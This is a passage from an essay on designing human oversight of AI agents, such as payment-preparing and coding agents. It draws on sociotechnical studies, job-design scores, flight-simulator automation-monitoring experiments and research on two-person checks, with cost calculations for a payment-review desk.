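| Misread amount | The agent reads the invoice | A program that adds up the individual items | An invoice and a transfer that disagree |

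Only the misread amount is visible on the approval screen. An alert, experienced approver could study the screen for ten minutes and find no sign of the other three faults, because the evidence is in the warehouse, in last month's invoices or has to be obtained by phone. The fraud is the worst case because, if a clerk has already entered the fraudster's account number in the supplier file, checking the payment against the file makes the payment look safer.

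More training or more breaks would do little to fix these three faults. The final approver is in much the same position as the papermakers at Hunsfos, who received the pulp after the best opportunity to correct it had passed. The approver can still stop the payment, but needs to know of a reason to do so.

Suppose the four daily faults consist of 2.5 duplicates, 1 missing delivery, 0.45 misread amounts and 0.05 frauds, or about one fraud a month. If the software search stops 90% of the duplicates, and the warehouse and the phone calls each stop 80% of the faults they are meant to catch, then

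faults stopped early = 2.5 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.8 = 3.09

That is slightly more than the 3 faults the skilled but fallible reviewer was supposed to catch at the end, and the variance table suggests that even 75% was optimistic for this reviewer.

The early checks also change the final approver's job. With 0.91 faults left in about 397 payments, the base rate falls from 1% to about 0.23%. Even if the approver still catches 75% of the remaining faults, a 63-second review now pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds about $400, compared with $93 before. The approver will probably catch less than 75%, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The job was already dull, and the early checks make it duller if the final checkpoint stays the same. A company that adds them should therefore redesign the approver's job at the same time, perhaps by moving the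 approver to the phone calls.

Variances also arise early in work with coding agents. The problem with the request to "clean up old branches" began with its wording, and a question from the agent at that point would have taken the user a few seconds to answer. The instructions that developers write before an agent starts also control variances near their source.

### Pay as a rival explanation

The coal and paper studies changed people's pay along with their jobs, so the pay changes may explain much of the results. Kelly's (1979) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Job redesign*, compared theories of job redesign with published cases and new ones. Kelly concluded that performance improved mainly because of pay, control, the elimination of labour and better methods. More interesting work was the main reason for only a minority of employees. Job redesign also had drawbacks for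 workers, including more intense work and job losses. Kelly conceded that this new theory also had shortcomings but thought it explained the cases better.

The first coal comparison fits this account. In the single team, 42% of possible earnings depended on the team's output, so every man lost money if the cycle fell behind. In the fourteen groups, men could earn extra by clearing up after one another. The single team also needed less management, and one of three supervisory posts became unnecessary.

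The paper mill fits it too. In the summer of 1966 managers became concerned about the cost of materials, but the operators carried on as before. Engelstad regards this as a sign that they were not just following management's directions, but one would also expect it if they were following a bonus that rewarded quality and ignored costs. But pay alone doesn't explain why quality slipped back in 1967, when the bonus was still in place. Engelstad blames managers who were by then occupied with other problems.

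Kelly's objection applies less to the comparison of the two self-organising coal teams, because both had the same pay agreement. The comparison is evidence that rotation helped. But because both teams also shared responsibility for the whole cycle, it can't show how much of the gap between the single team and the fourteen groups was due to pay.

Sociotechnical researchers could reply that pay belongs to the social side of the system, where Emery did include it. That reply defends the theory, but it changes the practical advice because redesigning the work would then include changing how people are paid. An employer who gives payment reviewers more varied work but still offers them a bonus for paying every supplier by Friday may have left the most important part unchanged.

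In a 1978 article, Kelly also argued that sociotechnical projects had seldom practised joint optimization. The studies described here support this. Both coal studies compared different ways of organising people around the same technology. At Hunsfos the researchers mostly changed the workers' jobs, training, pay and access to information, and the technical changes were fairly small. These studies are therefore evidence that the same technology can support better and worse ways of organising work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a company gains by designing work and technology together.

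Joint optimization may be easier with agents. Nobody could redesign a coal cutter to suit a particular team, but a company can often change an agent's stopping points or the information on its approval screen within a day. A company that buys its agent from a vendor may have fewer options, so it would need to think about reviewers' jobs before signing the contract.

### From coal faces to agents

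The coal studies measured output and attendance, and the Hunsfos mill measured pulp quality. None planted faults to see what share people caught. Quality is the closest of these measures to the purpose of a checkpoint, but the Hunsfos operators improved it by changing how they made the pulp, not by inspecting someone else's work. A team of reviewers could be happier, faster and less often absent than a single approver, and still miss the same proportion of fraudulent payments.

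The difference in feedback is more serious. A miner who did careless work left a mess that the next shift could see. Engelstad lists what a self-regulating production unit needs, including a standard for its output, a device that detects deviations from the standard, and someone who can turn that information into new instructions. The mill had no device to measure the moisture of the chips in the boilers, so the boilermen learned less. Payment reviewers have no measure of the faults they miss. Until they have one, more freedom to organise their work won't help them improve it.

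Trist and colleagues also limited their conclusion to work whose parts depend on one another and whose workers can do one another's tasks. A filler could take over from a puller. A reviewer could prepare a few payments by hand if the agent failed, but not 400 a day, and the agent can't phone a worried supplier unless the company builds that in. The people around an agent may be able to do one another's tasks, so the second condition probably fits them better than it fits the people and the agent together. Even with teams made up only of people, later trials of self-management have had mixed results.

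Much agent work is also less predictable than mining or pulping. Austrom and Ordowich, in *Design of Nonroutine Work Systems*, note that sociotechnical practice from the 1950s to the 1970s reflected typical workplaces of the time, whereas knowledge work is seldom repeated and deals with loosely defined problems. A variance table needs a reasonably stable sequence of steps, which payments have. A coding agent may take a different route each time, so its users can list in advance broad sources of trouble, such as unclear requests or access to live data, but not every fault.

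Sociotechnical theory never prescribed one best layout. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the Digital Coal Mines* describes how Pava extended the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, with self-managing teams for routine work, project teams for mixed work, and looser coalitions for nonroutine work. Under that scheme, the payment desk would call for a standing team, while an unusual software migration by an agent might call for a temporary group that includes whoever knows the old system.

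The reasoning about information depends least on the setting. An approver can't tell from an invoice that a delivery is missing, whether a clerk or an agent prepared the payment. The reasoning about how the fourteen groups made work for one another also applies to agents. A company that judges an agent only by how many payments or lines of code it produces has an incentive to choose one that leaves extra checking to the reviewer, and that checking may not appear in anyone's figures.

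### Two maintenance systems

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies these ideas to two cases of AI that predicts when machines will break down. One is the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, where Herrmann interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. The other is a pump manufacturer that monitors pumps at its customers' sites.

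Some interviewees imagined a workflow in which nearly every warning is correct. The AI would detect a problem, propose a repair, find a time slot and order the parts, while a supervisor approved each step. Herrmann expects this job to be monotonous and to encourage too much trust in the system, since the supervisor would handle many warnings about many different machines. The plant operators added that such a supervisor would lack the experience of looking after the machines every day.

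In the alternative design, the operator watches the plant as well as the AI's warnings, and either the operator or the AI can raise a problem. The operator inspects the machine before deciding whether to repair it, and either may suggest how. When the AI gets something wrong, people also decide whether to change the system. They therefore keep using their knowledge of the machines and have a reason to look into false alarms.

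The car manufacturer's middle managers feared instead that operators might adjust the warning thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work, and considered allowing only a few "key users" to make changes. The operators thought key users would be too far from the machines to make good decisions. Both concerns are reasonable, but Cherns's principle of control near the source addresses only the operators'. Herrmann describes a compromise in which operators try out a change and then a team, including their immediate supervisors, decides whether to keep it.

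The pump manufacturer came closer to joint optimization. Its AI flagged unusual readings without making the reasons obvious, so service technicians and data analysts investigated them together. Once they understood the cause of a reading, they could add a rule to the company's older warning software, which shows why it raises an alarm. The technicians learned to interpret data, the analysts learned about pumps, and the next warning of that kind was easier to check.

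Herrmann did not measure how many faults either arrangement caught, and several of the options were still untried proposals. The interviews are more informative about what such arrangements require. Employees need time during the working day to examine the AI's reasons, and assurance that their supervisors will support them when they overrule it. At the car manufacturer, checking a warning also meant going to the machine, and there were so many false alarms during testing that operators saved up warnings and chose which ones to check.

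## Giving overseers varied work and control over faults

The plant operators Herrmann interviewed wanted to look after the machines as well as the warnings about them. The company with the payment desk could similarly put its reviewer in charge of one group of suppliers, to find out why payments to them go wrong and correct the agents' instructions, instead of having the reviewer approve all 400 payments. Most people would probably prefer this job, but it's harder to tell whether they would catch more faults, because researchers have mostly measured satisfaction, machine downtime or attention in a simulator.

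### A score for the payment job

In *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, Hackman and Oldham (1974) set out a questionnaire that measures how motivating a job is. It is based on their job characteristics model, in which people are motivated, satisfied and effective if they find their work meaningful, feel responsible for the results and know what the results are. Five characteristics of a job are supposed to create these conditions, and employees rate each characteristic from 1 to 7. The table gives plausible ratings for the current payment approver and for someone who is responsible for a group of suppliers.

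| Characteristic | What it means | Approver | Supplier owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job requires different activities and skills | 2 | 5 |
| Task identity | The person completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome | 1 | 5 |
| Task significance | The work affects other people's lives or work | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | The person decides when and how to do the work | 2 | 5 |
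| Feedback | The work itself shows the person how well they are doing | 1 | 5 |

Variety, identity and significance all make work meaningful, so Hackman and Oldham average them. They then multiply by autonomy, which creates a sense of responsibility, and by feedback:

score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

approver = (2 + 1 + 6) / 3 × 2 × 1 = 6

supplier owner = (5 + 5 + 6) / 3 × 5 × 5 ≈ 133

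The score can range from 1 to 343. The approver's work is as important as the supplier owner's, but that importance raises the score only slightly when the approver has no say in the work and never learns how it turned out.

A score of 133 is close to the average of 134 that Hackman and Oldham found when supervisors rated 46 jobs in business organisations. The researchers also watched 38 jobs for an hour or two each, and their ratings averaged 100. The redesigned payment job would therefore be ordinary, and the present job is exceptionally poor.

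The questionnaire's results can depend on who fills it in. Employees and supervisors agreed moderately well about most job characteristics, but hardly at all about how much feedback employees got from supervisors and co-workers (a correlation of 0.07). The survey measures this feedback separately and leaves it out of the score. The comparison covered at most 21 jobs, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, managers who believe that reviewers hear about their mistakes should check with the reviewers.

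### Multiplying or adding the ratings

Suppose the company can't afford the whole redesign. It could tell the approver about every fault found later, which might raise feedback from 1 to 5. Or it could give the approver more varied work and let them follow each payment from invoice to transfer, which might raise variety and identity to 5. The better choice depends on whether one multiplies the ratings or adds up all five.

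| Change to the approver's job | Score by Hackman and Oldham's formula | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| Better feedback | 30 | 16 |
| More variety and a whole task | 11 | 19 |
| Full redesign | 133 | 26 |

The evidence favours adding the scores for job characteristics over multiplying them. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and, according to *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001), found that the simple sum predicted outcomes better than Hackman and Oldham's formula. A later analysis of 195 positions by Hinton and Biderman found no evidence for multiplying. One study of 94 nursing employees did favour multiplying, but for the different purpose of detecting whether some people respond to a good job more than others do.

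Reviewers at a checkpoint need feedback to improve their judgment as well as to stay motivated, so the company would be making a mistake if it started with variety there, even though variety comes first on the simple sum. The score measures how motivating a job is, not how well anyone can do it, so it leaves out the effect of feedback on judgment.

### Satisfaction and performance

Boonzaier and colleagues quote figures from Fried and Ferris showing that job characteristics are much more closely correlated with how people feel than with how well they perform. The figures are cautious, as the true correlation should be higher in about 90% of settings. Feedback had the strongest correlation with general job satisfaction, at 0.43, and skill variety had the strongest with motivation, at 0.52. Correlations with job performance ranged from 0 to 0.13.

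A cautious figure can be low because a link is weak everywhere or because it varies greatly between settings. Fried and Ferris found that the link with performance did vary between studies, so better jobs may improve performance considerably in some workplaces and not at all in others. Their analysis suggested that this depends partly on how much employees want to learn and develop at work. Boonzaier and colleagues seriously question whether that desire plays the part the model gives it. A cautious employer could offer the supplier jobs first to people who want them, and would lose nothing if the desire to learn turned out not to matter.

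A larger, later analysis is more encouraging. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, combined 259 studies with almost 220,000 participants and found that motivational characteristics of jobs explained 34% of the variation in job satisfaction and 25% of the variation in subjective performance.

"Subjective" performance means performance as somebody judged it, which matters for a payment desk. A manager can see whether a reviewer is quick, helpful and punctual, but not which fraudulent payments the reviewer approved. A reviewer in a better-designed job could therefore earn a higher rating without catching more faults.

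Most of this research also compares people in different jobs at one point in time. Employers may give the interesting jobs to people who already perform well, and high performers may describe their jobs more generously. Boonzaier and colleagues also report a review by Stone in which more complex jobs went with better performance in 11 field studies (a correlation of 0.30) but with worse performance in three laboratory studies (−0.26). Perhaps the laboratory studies ended before participants had mastered the harder task. If so, a new supplier owner might do worse than the old approver for the first few weeks, and a company that judged the change after a month could draw the wrong conclusion.

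### Operators who dealt with their own faults

Studies that change a job and then measure the output are more convincing. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines through such a change. Under the usual arrangement, which they call specialist control, operators only ran and watched the machines, while engineers or other specialists dealt with problems. Under operator control, operators dealt with most problems themselves.

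The operators' old job closely resembles the approver's. They watched automated equipment that mostly worked, and when it didn't, someone else did the interesting part. After the change, the machines had less downtime, especially those with the most variable problems. The operators found the work more satisfying and felt less pressure, although they had more to do.

Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) followed a robotics line before and after a similar change. At first the gain came from quicker repairs, but later the operators also prevented faults.

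Repairs became quicker first and faults became rarer later, which helps to explain the gain. Once operators are allowed to repair a machine, they can do so immediately instead of waiting for an engineer. Prevention takes longer because they first have to find out what causes the faults. If the operators had just tried harder after the change, one might expect everything to improve at once. With only one line, something else could have changed at about the same time, but a new machine part or a better batch of materials would not obviously produce improvements in this order.

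### Why frequent and varied faults make the difference

Letting operators fix faults helps most on a troublesome machine. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer takes 15 minutes to arrive and 5 minutes to fix a stoppage, while the operator can start at once but needs 8 minutes. The operator then saves 12 minutes per stoppage, so the machine that stops most often gains the most time.

| | Stoppages per shift | Idle time under specialist control | Idle time under operator control | Minutes saved |
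|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady machine | 1 | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 |
| Troublesome machine | 10 | 200 minutes | 80 minutes | 120 |

The operator of the troublesome machine also has ten chances per shift to learn what makes it stop, while the operator of the steady machine has one. If what they learn prevents half of the stoppages, idle time falls by another 40 minutes on the troublesome machine and by 4 minutes on the steady one.

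Variety matters for a different reason. When a machine always fails in the same way, an engineer can remove the cause or write a short procedure, and it makes little difference who follows it. When it fails in many ways, the right response depends on what the machine was doing beforehand, which the operator was there to see and the engineer was not.

The same reasoning suggests that a supplier owner would learn to prevent duplicate invoices more easily than fraud. The desk receives about 2.5 duplicate invoices a day. An owner would soon notice if a supplier sent every bill by both post and email, and could instruct the agent to look for the pair. Fraud turns up about once a month across all 400 daily payments. If four people each own a quarter of the suppliers, each would see a fraud about once every four months, which is too seldom to learn much from. Telling one another about their cases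 would give the owners more examples of rare faults.

Coding agents are probably more like the troublesome machine than payments are, because their faults are more varied. A developer who finds out why an agent changed the wrong file, and then corrects its standing instructions, does what the operators did under operator control. If the developer only rejects the change and asks again, the cause remains and the agent may repeat the mistake.

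A large difference between these factories and a checkpoint is that a stopped machine is obvious to anyone nearby, whereas a payment to a fraudster goes through like any other. Operator control shortened and prevented visible stoppages, so these studies don't show that it helps people detect hidden faults. The measure of success is also less reliable at a payment desk. Idle time falls only if the machine runs, but the number of problems an agent reports can fall either because there are fewer problems or because an owner has told the agent to report fewer of them.

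*Advanced manufacturing technology and work design* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990), a companion paper, sets out a framework for machine operators' jobs based on control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production and social interaction. The framework is a useful check on the redesign because an employer can easily increase one of these and forget another. The current approver is responsible for 400 payments a day but has almost no control over them. If the company names supplier owners but an IT department takes three weeks to change an agent's instructions, the owners will have more responsibility and about as little control as before.

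### Ten minutes of manual control

Experiments in flight simulators address detection more directly. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used much the same set-up as the complacency experiments. People flew by hand while backing up an automated engine monitor, over three half-hour sessions.

Midway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did this. For a control group, the task stayed automated throughout.

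Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes an early version of the experiment with 18 people. All three groups caught about 35% of the failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that could take over caught about 62%, while the control group caught about 30%. Experienced pilots monitored better than the others overall, and they also improved after manual control.

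The improvement faded over about the next half hour. Another group of participants took over the task twice and kept a higher detection rate for longer.

A fixed schedule of manual work was about as effective as one adjusted to each person's results. This is convenient for employers, who seldom know a reviewer's detection rate and so couldn't assign manual work only to those who need it.

Switching too often may hurt performance. Morrison's report describes another experiment in which people could hand the steering to the automation for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. Those who switched more often performed worse. The analysis was preliminary, and switching may not have been the cause, because people who were struggling may have handed over the steering more often.

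### Why it worked in the simulator

Manual control may have drawn people back into a task they had stopped attending to, but it also gave them more faults to catch. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, used the same kind of simulation with 16 engine problems in every ten minutes. The automation handled either 14 or 9 of them, leaving 2 or 7 for the participant. Someone who takes over such a task has to catch all 16. People tend to do better after practising with frequent signals, so the participants in the later experiment may have improved because faults had recently been common, not because they had done the work by hand.

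The two explanations lead to different predictions for payment review. If involvement makes reviewers more careful, those who prepare some payments by hand should review the rest more carefully. If the frequency of faults matters instead, preparing payments by hand won't help much, because duplicate invoices will arrive just as often, and planting faults would be the better remedy.

Working by hand doesn't always make a problem easier to notice at the time, either. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) gave 20 professional pilots two slowly developing faults in a simulator, once with the autopilot and once without. The pilots noticed a failing engine after about 20 seconds either way. They noticed ice building up after 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

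With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots discovered the engine failure from an engine gauge, compared with 7 when they flew by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the autopilot freed the pilots to scan their instruments. Ice did not show on any display, so the pilots had to feel it in the controls or wait until the aircraft began to stall. On autopilot, pilots who kept their hands on the moving control column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who didn't. The pilots chose whether to keep their hands there, so those who did may just have been more careful.

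Two pilots flying by hand noticed the ice on their aircraft only when the plane began to stall. They seem to have corrected for it repeatedly without realising. A clerk could likewise keep retyping amounts that an agent misreads on one supplier's invoices, without wondering why the errors recur. The supplier owner's job should include time to record each fault and look for its cause, as well as fix it.

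Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies in which control moved back and forth between people and automation. People handled failures and critical events somewhat better than with fixed arrangements, by about 0.30 standard deviations, so the average person with flexible automation did better than about 62% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.55, so the true benefit could be negligible. Many of these systems took work away from busy people instead of giving it back to idle ones, which makes the average a poor guide to the value of manual practice. The benefit tended to be larger where task demands varied more, which agrees with what Wall and colleagues found in the factory.

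### Rotation and unaided work

In job rotation, people change tasks on a schedule. This can relieve boredom and, as in the coal mines, teach people how their jobs fit together, but its effect depends largely on which tasks they rotate between. Suppose the approver spends the morning on supplier payments, the early afternoon on travel expenses and the rest of the day on refunds, always approving what an agent has prepared. Skill variety might rise from 2 to 3, but the score would rise only from 6 to about 6.7, because the approver still wouldn't complete anything, make decisions or learn about the results. Rotating between reviewing payments, phoning suppliers and investigating faults would change the job much more.

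Unaided work is a kind of rotation in which people regularly work without the agent. It is meant to preserve skills that fade with disuse and to let newer staff learn them. At the payment desk, a reviewer might prepare 20 of the 400 daily payments from the original invoices.

Nobody knows whether 20 would be enough. The simulator experiments show that ten minutes of manual control can improve monitoring for a while, but they measured attention over an hour and a half, not skill over several years. None of the studies Johnson pooled measured long-term skill retention, and only two tested people without automation afterwards. One found no difference between flexible and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after flexible automation. Research on skill fade has estimated how quickly people on average lose skills, mostly physical ones, without practice, but not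 how little practice would prevent the loss.

The cost is easier to estimate. If a payment takes six minutes to prepare by hand, 20 of them take two hours. At $40 an hour that is $80, less the $14 it would have cost to review those payments. The net cost is $66 a day, so the practice would have to prevent about $1,300 in losses every 20 working days to break even. That seems achievable where payments are large. But if the company adds no staff, the reviewer has only five hours left for the other 380 payments, or 47 seconds each instead of 63, and the company could easily lose more from hurried reviews than it gains from the practice.

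Which payments the reviewer prepares also matters. If they prepared 20 random payments a day, they would see a duplicate or a missing delivery about once a week, and a fraud about once in 400 working days. They would learn what normal invoices look like, which is useful to a new clerk, but almost nothing about fraud. The company could use some of the practice time for old cases with known outcomes, including past frauds. The reviewer could decide on each one and find out straight away whether they were right, and mistakes would carry no risk.

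For coding agents, the equivalent is for a developer to regularly find and fix an error without AI. Writing routine code by hand would take longer and give less practice in the skills a reviewer needs.

### Competition for attention

All of these remedies give overseers more to do, which seems to invite the problem they should solve. People in the simulator monitored the automation well when they had no other tasks, but missed its failures when they did. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 24 people watched the engines more accurately when automation took over the steering for ten minutes, although this benefit shrank with practice. By this reasoning, a company that wants careful reviews should take tasks away from the reviewer.

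The objection holds for tasks that people do at the same time. A supplier owner who answers the phone while approving payments will probably miss more faults than the current approver does. But in the later simulator experiment, monitoring improved after the ten minutes of manual control, and the reviewer can likewise do the new tasks before or after reviewing.

The factory operators could repair a stopped machine without neglecting their monitoring, at least if they were in charge of only one, because a stopped machine needs no watching. This may partly explain why they felt less pressure with more duties. A payment desk can do the same by pausing the queue whenever the owner investigates a fault. Agents can wait, and few supplier payments have to leave within the hour.

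Dividing the suppliers among four people also shortens the time each person spends reviewing. An owner with 100 payments a day, at the current 63 seconds each, has 105 minutes of reviewing, which can be split into three 35-minute sessions. Complacency in the simulator took about 20 minutes to appear, so shorter sessions might be better. Between sessions, the owner can phone suppliers, look into faults and do ordinary accounts work. Someone else should still approve any change an owner makes to a supplier's bank details.

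The four owners together spend the same seven hours reviewing as the single approver did. If each also spends an hour a day investigating faults and correcting instructions, that adds $160 a day, plus the cost of training. The change pays for itself if it stops one more fault a day and the average fault costs more than $160. The company can't determine from the factory studies or the simulator experiments whether it will, so it would be sensible to start with one group of suppliers and compare the results.

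This schedule won't work on some days. When hundreds of invoices fall due on the last day of the month, pausing the queue makes payments late, and people will be tempted to take calls while approving payments. The owners should then postpone the investigations and practice until the following week and only review, in short turns.

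## Groups that share responsibility for a set of agents

Each of the four supplier owners would see a fraud only about once every four months, and an owner whose suppliers all billed on the same day would have to review the invoices alone. The company could instead make the four people jointly responsible for all 400 payments and for the agents that prepare them. Sociotechnical researchers call a team that is responsible for a whole task and decides internally who does what, like the single team at the Durham coal face, a semi-autonomous group.

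Members of such a group can learn from one another's cases and fill in for one another. But people who share responsibility for a check may each leave it to the others, so the company has to decide who is responsible for what.

### How a semi-autonomous group works

Hackman (1976), in *The Design of Self-Managing Work Groups*, identified four features that effective self-managing groups seemed to share. They have a whole task that members find meaningful. Each member can do several of the jobs, or learns to. The group chooses its own methods and schedule, decides who does which job, and sometimes decides who may join. Pay and feedback depend on what the group achieves.

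At the payment desk, the whole task might be paying the right supplier the right amount, from the arrival of an invoice to the end of any dispute about it, including responsibility for the agents' instructions. A group that only approved transfers would have only part of the task, even if its members could divide the approvals as they liked.

The group also needs a clear boundary with the rest of the company. For example, the purchasing department decides what to buy, and the group decides how to pay for it. Hackman suggests that the supervisor help the group manage this boundary and leave routine decisions and crises to the members. The payment group's supervisor would persuade the IT department to let members edit the agents' instructions and get the warehouse to report missing deliveries, but would not decide who reviews on Tuesday. Hackman warns that supervisors may feel their job has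 lost its meaning, and advises against forming a group unless managers are willing to give it real control.

According to Hackman, a group's results depend on its effort, its knowledge and skill, and its strategy for doing the work. How much each of these matters depends on how far the technology already fixes it:

weight of a factor = 1 − degree to which the technology constrains it

On a mechanised assembly line, the machine sets the pace and procedure, and the work needs little skill. All three weights are close to zero, so it hardly matters whether the workers form a group. Hackman offered this as an untested first attempt at a theory, but it suggests a useful check on plans for human oversight. If agents send payments to reviewers at a fixed rate, and the screen allows only "approve" or "reject", the technology largely determines the group's effort and strategy. Calling the reviewers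 a team would change little unless they could also pause the queue, look for other evidence and correct the agents.

Groups with this freedom can still use it badly. Hackman found that members rarely test whether their usual way of working suits the task, even when someone tells them it would help. A payment group might get used to approving requests to pay familiar suppliers without reading them, and new members would learn this as the normal way to work. Hackman thinks someone outside the group probably has to prompt it to change such habits. The supervisor could show the group which faults it missed last quarter and let the members work out what to do about them.

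Some work doesn't suit a group. Hackman's example is telephone installers who each drive their own truck and deal only with a dispatcher. Individual jobs might also suit four supplier owners better if each had separate suppliers and separate agents. The case for a group is stronger if they share the agents, because an instruction that one person edits affects everyone's payments. Even so, Hackman favoured "rather conservative use" of self-managing groups, because they are usually harder to create and maintain than improved individual jobs.

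### Mixed results in companies

In a trial that Wall, Kemp and colleagues reported in 1986, employees in autonomous groups became more satisfied with their work, and the gain lasted. Their motivation and performance did not improve. The company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors, but more employees left.

A payment desk with the same results would miss as many faults as before, at a lower cost. It might later do worse, because people who leave take their knowledge of the suppliers with them, and a company without supervisors has nobody to question a group's habits. The higher turnover may also have made the gain in satisfaction look larger, if the people who left were those who disliked the groups.

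Results from other trials range from better productivity and quality to worse performance. Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign*, note that some trials, including the one from 1986, also gave employees new training, which makes it hard to tell what the groups themselves contributed. They studied a change to semi-autonomous teams separately from training. Employees put in more effort, used more of their skills and solved problems better, but the gains depended on the organisation's systems for rewards, feedback and information. The benefits were large where those systems were poor, with no discernible difference where they already worked well.

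Morgeson and colleagues explain this by treating teams as a substitute for the missing systems, since teammates motivate and inform one another. At a payment desk where the approver never hears about mistakes, a team could fill that gap only if at least one member finds out which approved payments were fraudulent. The study also measured how people perceived employees' behaviour, which is weak evidence about hidden faults.

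### Forming a group while introducing agents

Beekun pooled 17 studies in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989). Productivity rose more where companies formed fully autonomous groups than where groups had only some autonomy or none. It also rose more where the change included extra pay, which supports Kelly's view that pay explains part of the success of job redesign. Where companies also changed their technology, productivity rose less and "escape behavior", such as absence, fell less.

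A company that forms a group to introduce agents is changing its technology at the same time, so it should expect a smaller gain than the most successful groups had. The result also seems hard to reconcile with joint optimization. One possible explanation is that employees had to learn new equipment and new jobs at once. Another is that companies chose the equipment first and then fitted groups around it, so they changed both without designing them together. With only 17 studies, other differences between the projects could also explain the result.

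An organization can plan the agents' tasks and the group's jobs together but introduce the group first. The payment company could form its group while people still prepare the payments by hand. The members would learn one another's jobs and get to know the suppliers, then hand invoices over to the agents one type at a time. The company would also have a record of how many faults the group found before it introduced the agents.

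An organization that gives a group shared responsibility for agents should keep measuring the results for more than a few months. Beekun's analysis of how results varied with project length counts against the idea that the productivity gains were a temporary response to attention. *Semi-Autonomous Work Teams* (Charles, 2000) was less encouraging about how teams felt and worked together. Surveys over 19 months in a factory that introduced nine teams showed early improvements in jobs, supervision and teamwork, but suggested that these benefits later declined.

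### How much a second reviewer adds

A group makes it easy to have two people check every payment. The benefit depends on whether they miss the same faults:

share caught by at least one = 1 − share missed by both

If each reviewer catches 50% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.5 · 0.5 = 25%, so together they catch 75%.

Reviewers tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder for everyone to see. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy half of faults, such as wrong totals, and 10% of the hard half, such as a fraudster's account number that matches the supplier file. Each reviewer then catches 50% of all faults. But 0.1² = 1% of the easy faults and 0.9² = 81% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, or 41% overall. Together they catch 59%, even if neither knows about the other. Pfeiffer (2020) gives similar reasons why double checks in hospitals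 have limited value: both people may face the same noise and the same confusing drug labels, and may share the same biases.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw data. Some people were solely responsible for this task, while others shared it with a partner at the next computer, whom they could not see or talk to.

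On average, people working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked 85 each. Pairs checked 125 different diagnoses between them, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had worked as hard as the people working alone and had chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated about half of the possible gain. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit from the second person. Because the automation never failed, it measured only checking.

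In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer of the failures included in the study than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

The table shows these possibilities for the payment desk. One reviewer who catches 50% of faults finds 2 of the 4 daily faults. A second review of all 400 payments takes another seven hours, which costs $280 at $40 an hour.

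| What happens with two reviewers | Share caught | Faults caught per day | Cost per extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their misses are unrelated | 75% | 3.0 | $280 |
| Some faults are hard for both | 59% | 2.4 | about $780 |
| Some faults are hard for both, and each reviewer catches a quarter fewer | 52% | 2.1 | about $3,600 |
| They miss exactly the same faults | 50% | 2.0 | No extra faults caught |

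The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently holds 2% of valid payments by mistake, the number of payments wrongly held rises from about 8 a day to nearly 16.

The same $280 might be better spent on a check that uses different evidence, such as phone calls to suppliers.

### Two people in a cockpit

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a flight simulation experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, sitting side by side. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

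On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. But the co-pilot also had to do multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a busy assistant more than that of adding a second person who was free to monitor.

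Students who learned beforehand how people over-rely on automation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training, but they did not notice more of the unannounced events. Telling people that they must verify instructions made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. The training on over-reliance reduced one form of automation bias without eliminating it, which modestly qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias.

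Results from other kinds of checking are also mostly disappointing. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. But *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more medication errors than one in a simulated case. A second person can therefore help, but a company shouldn't assume that one will.

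### Keeping checks independent

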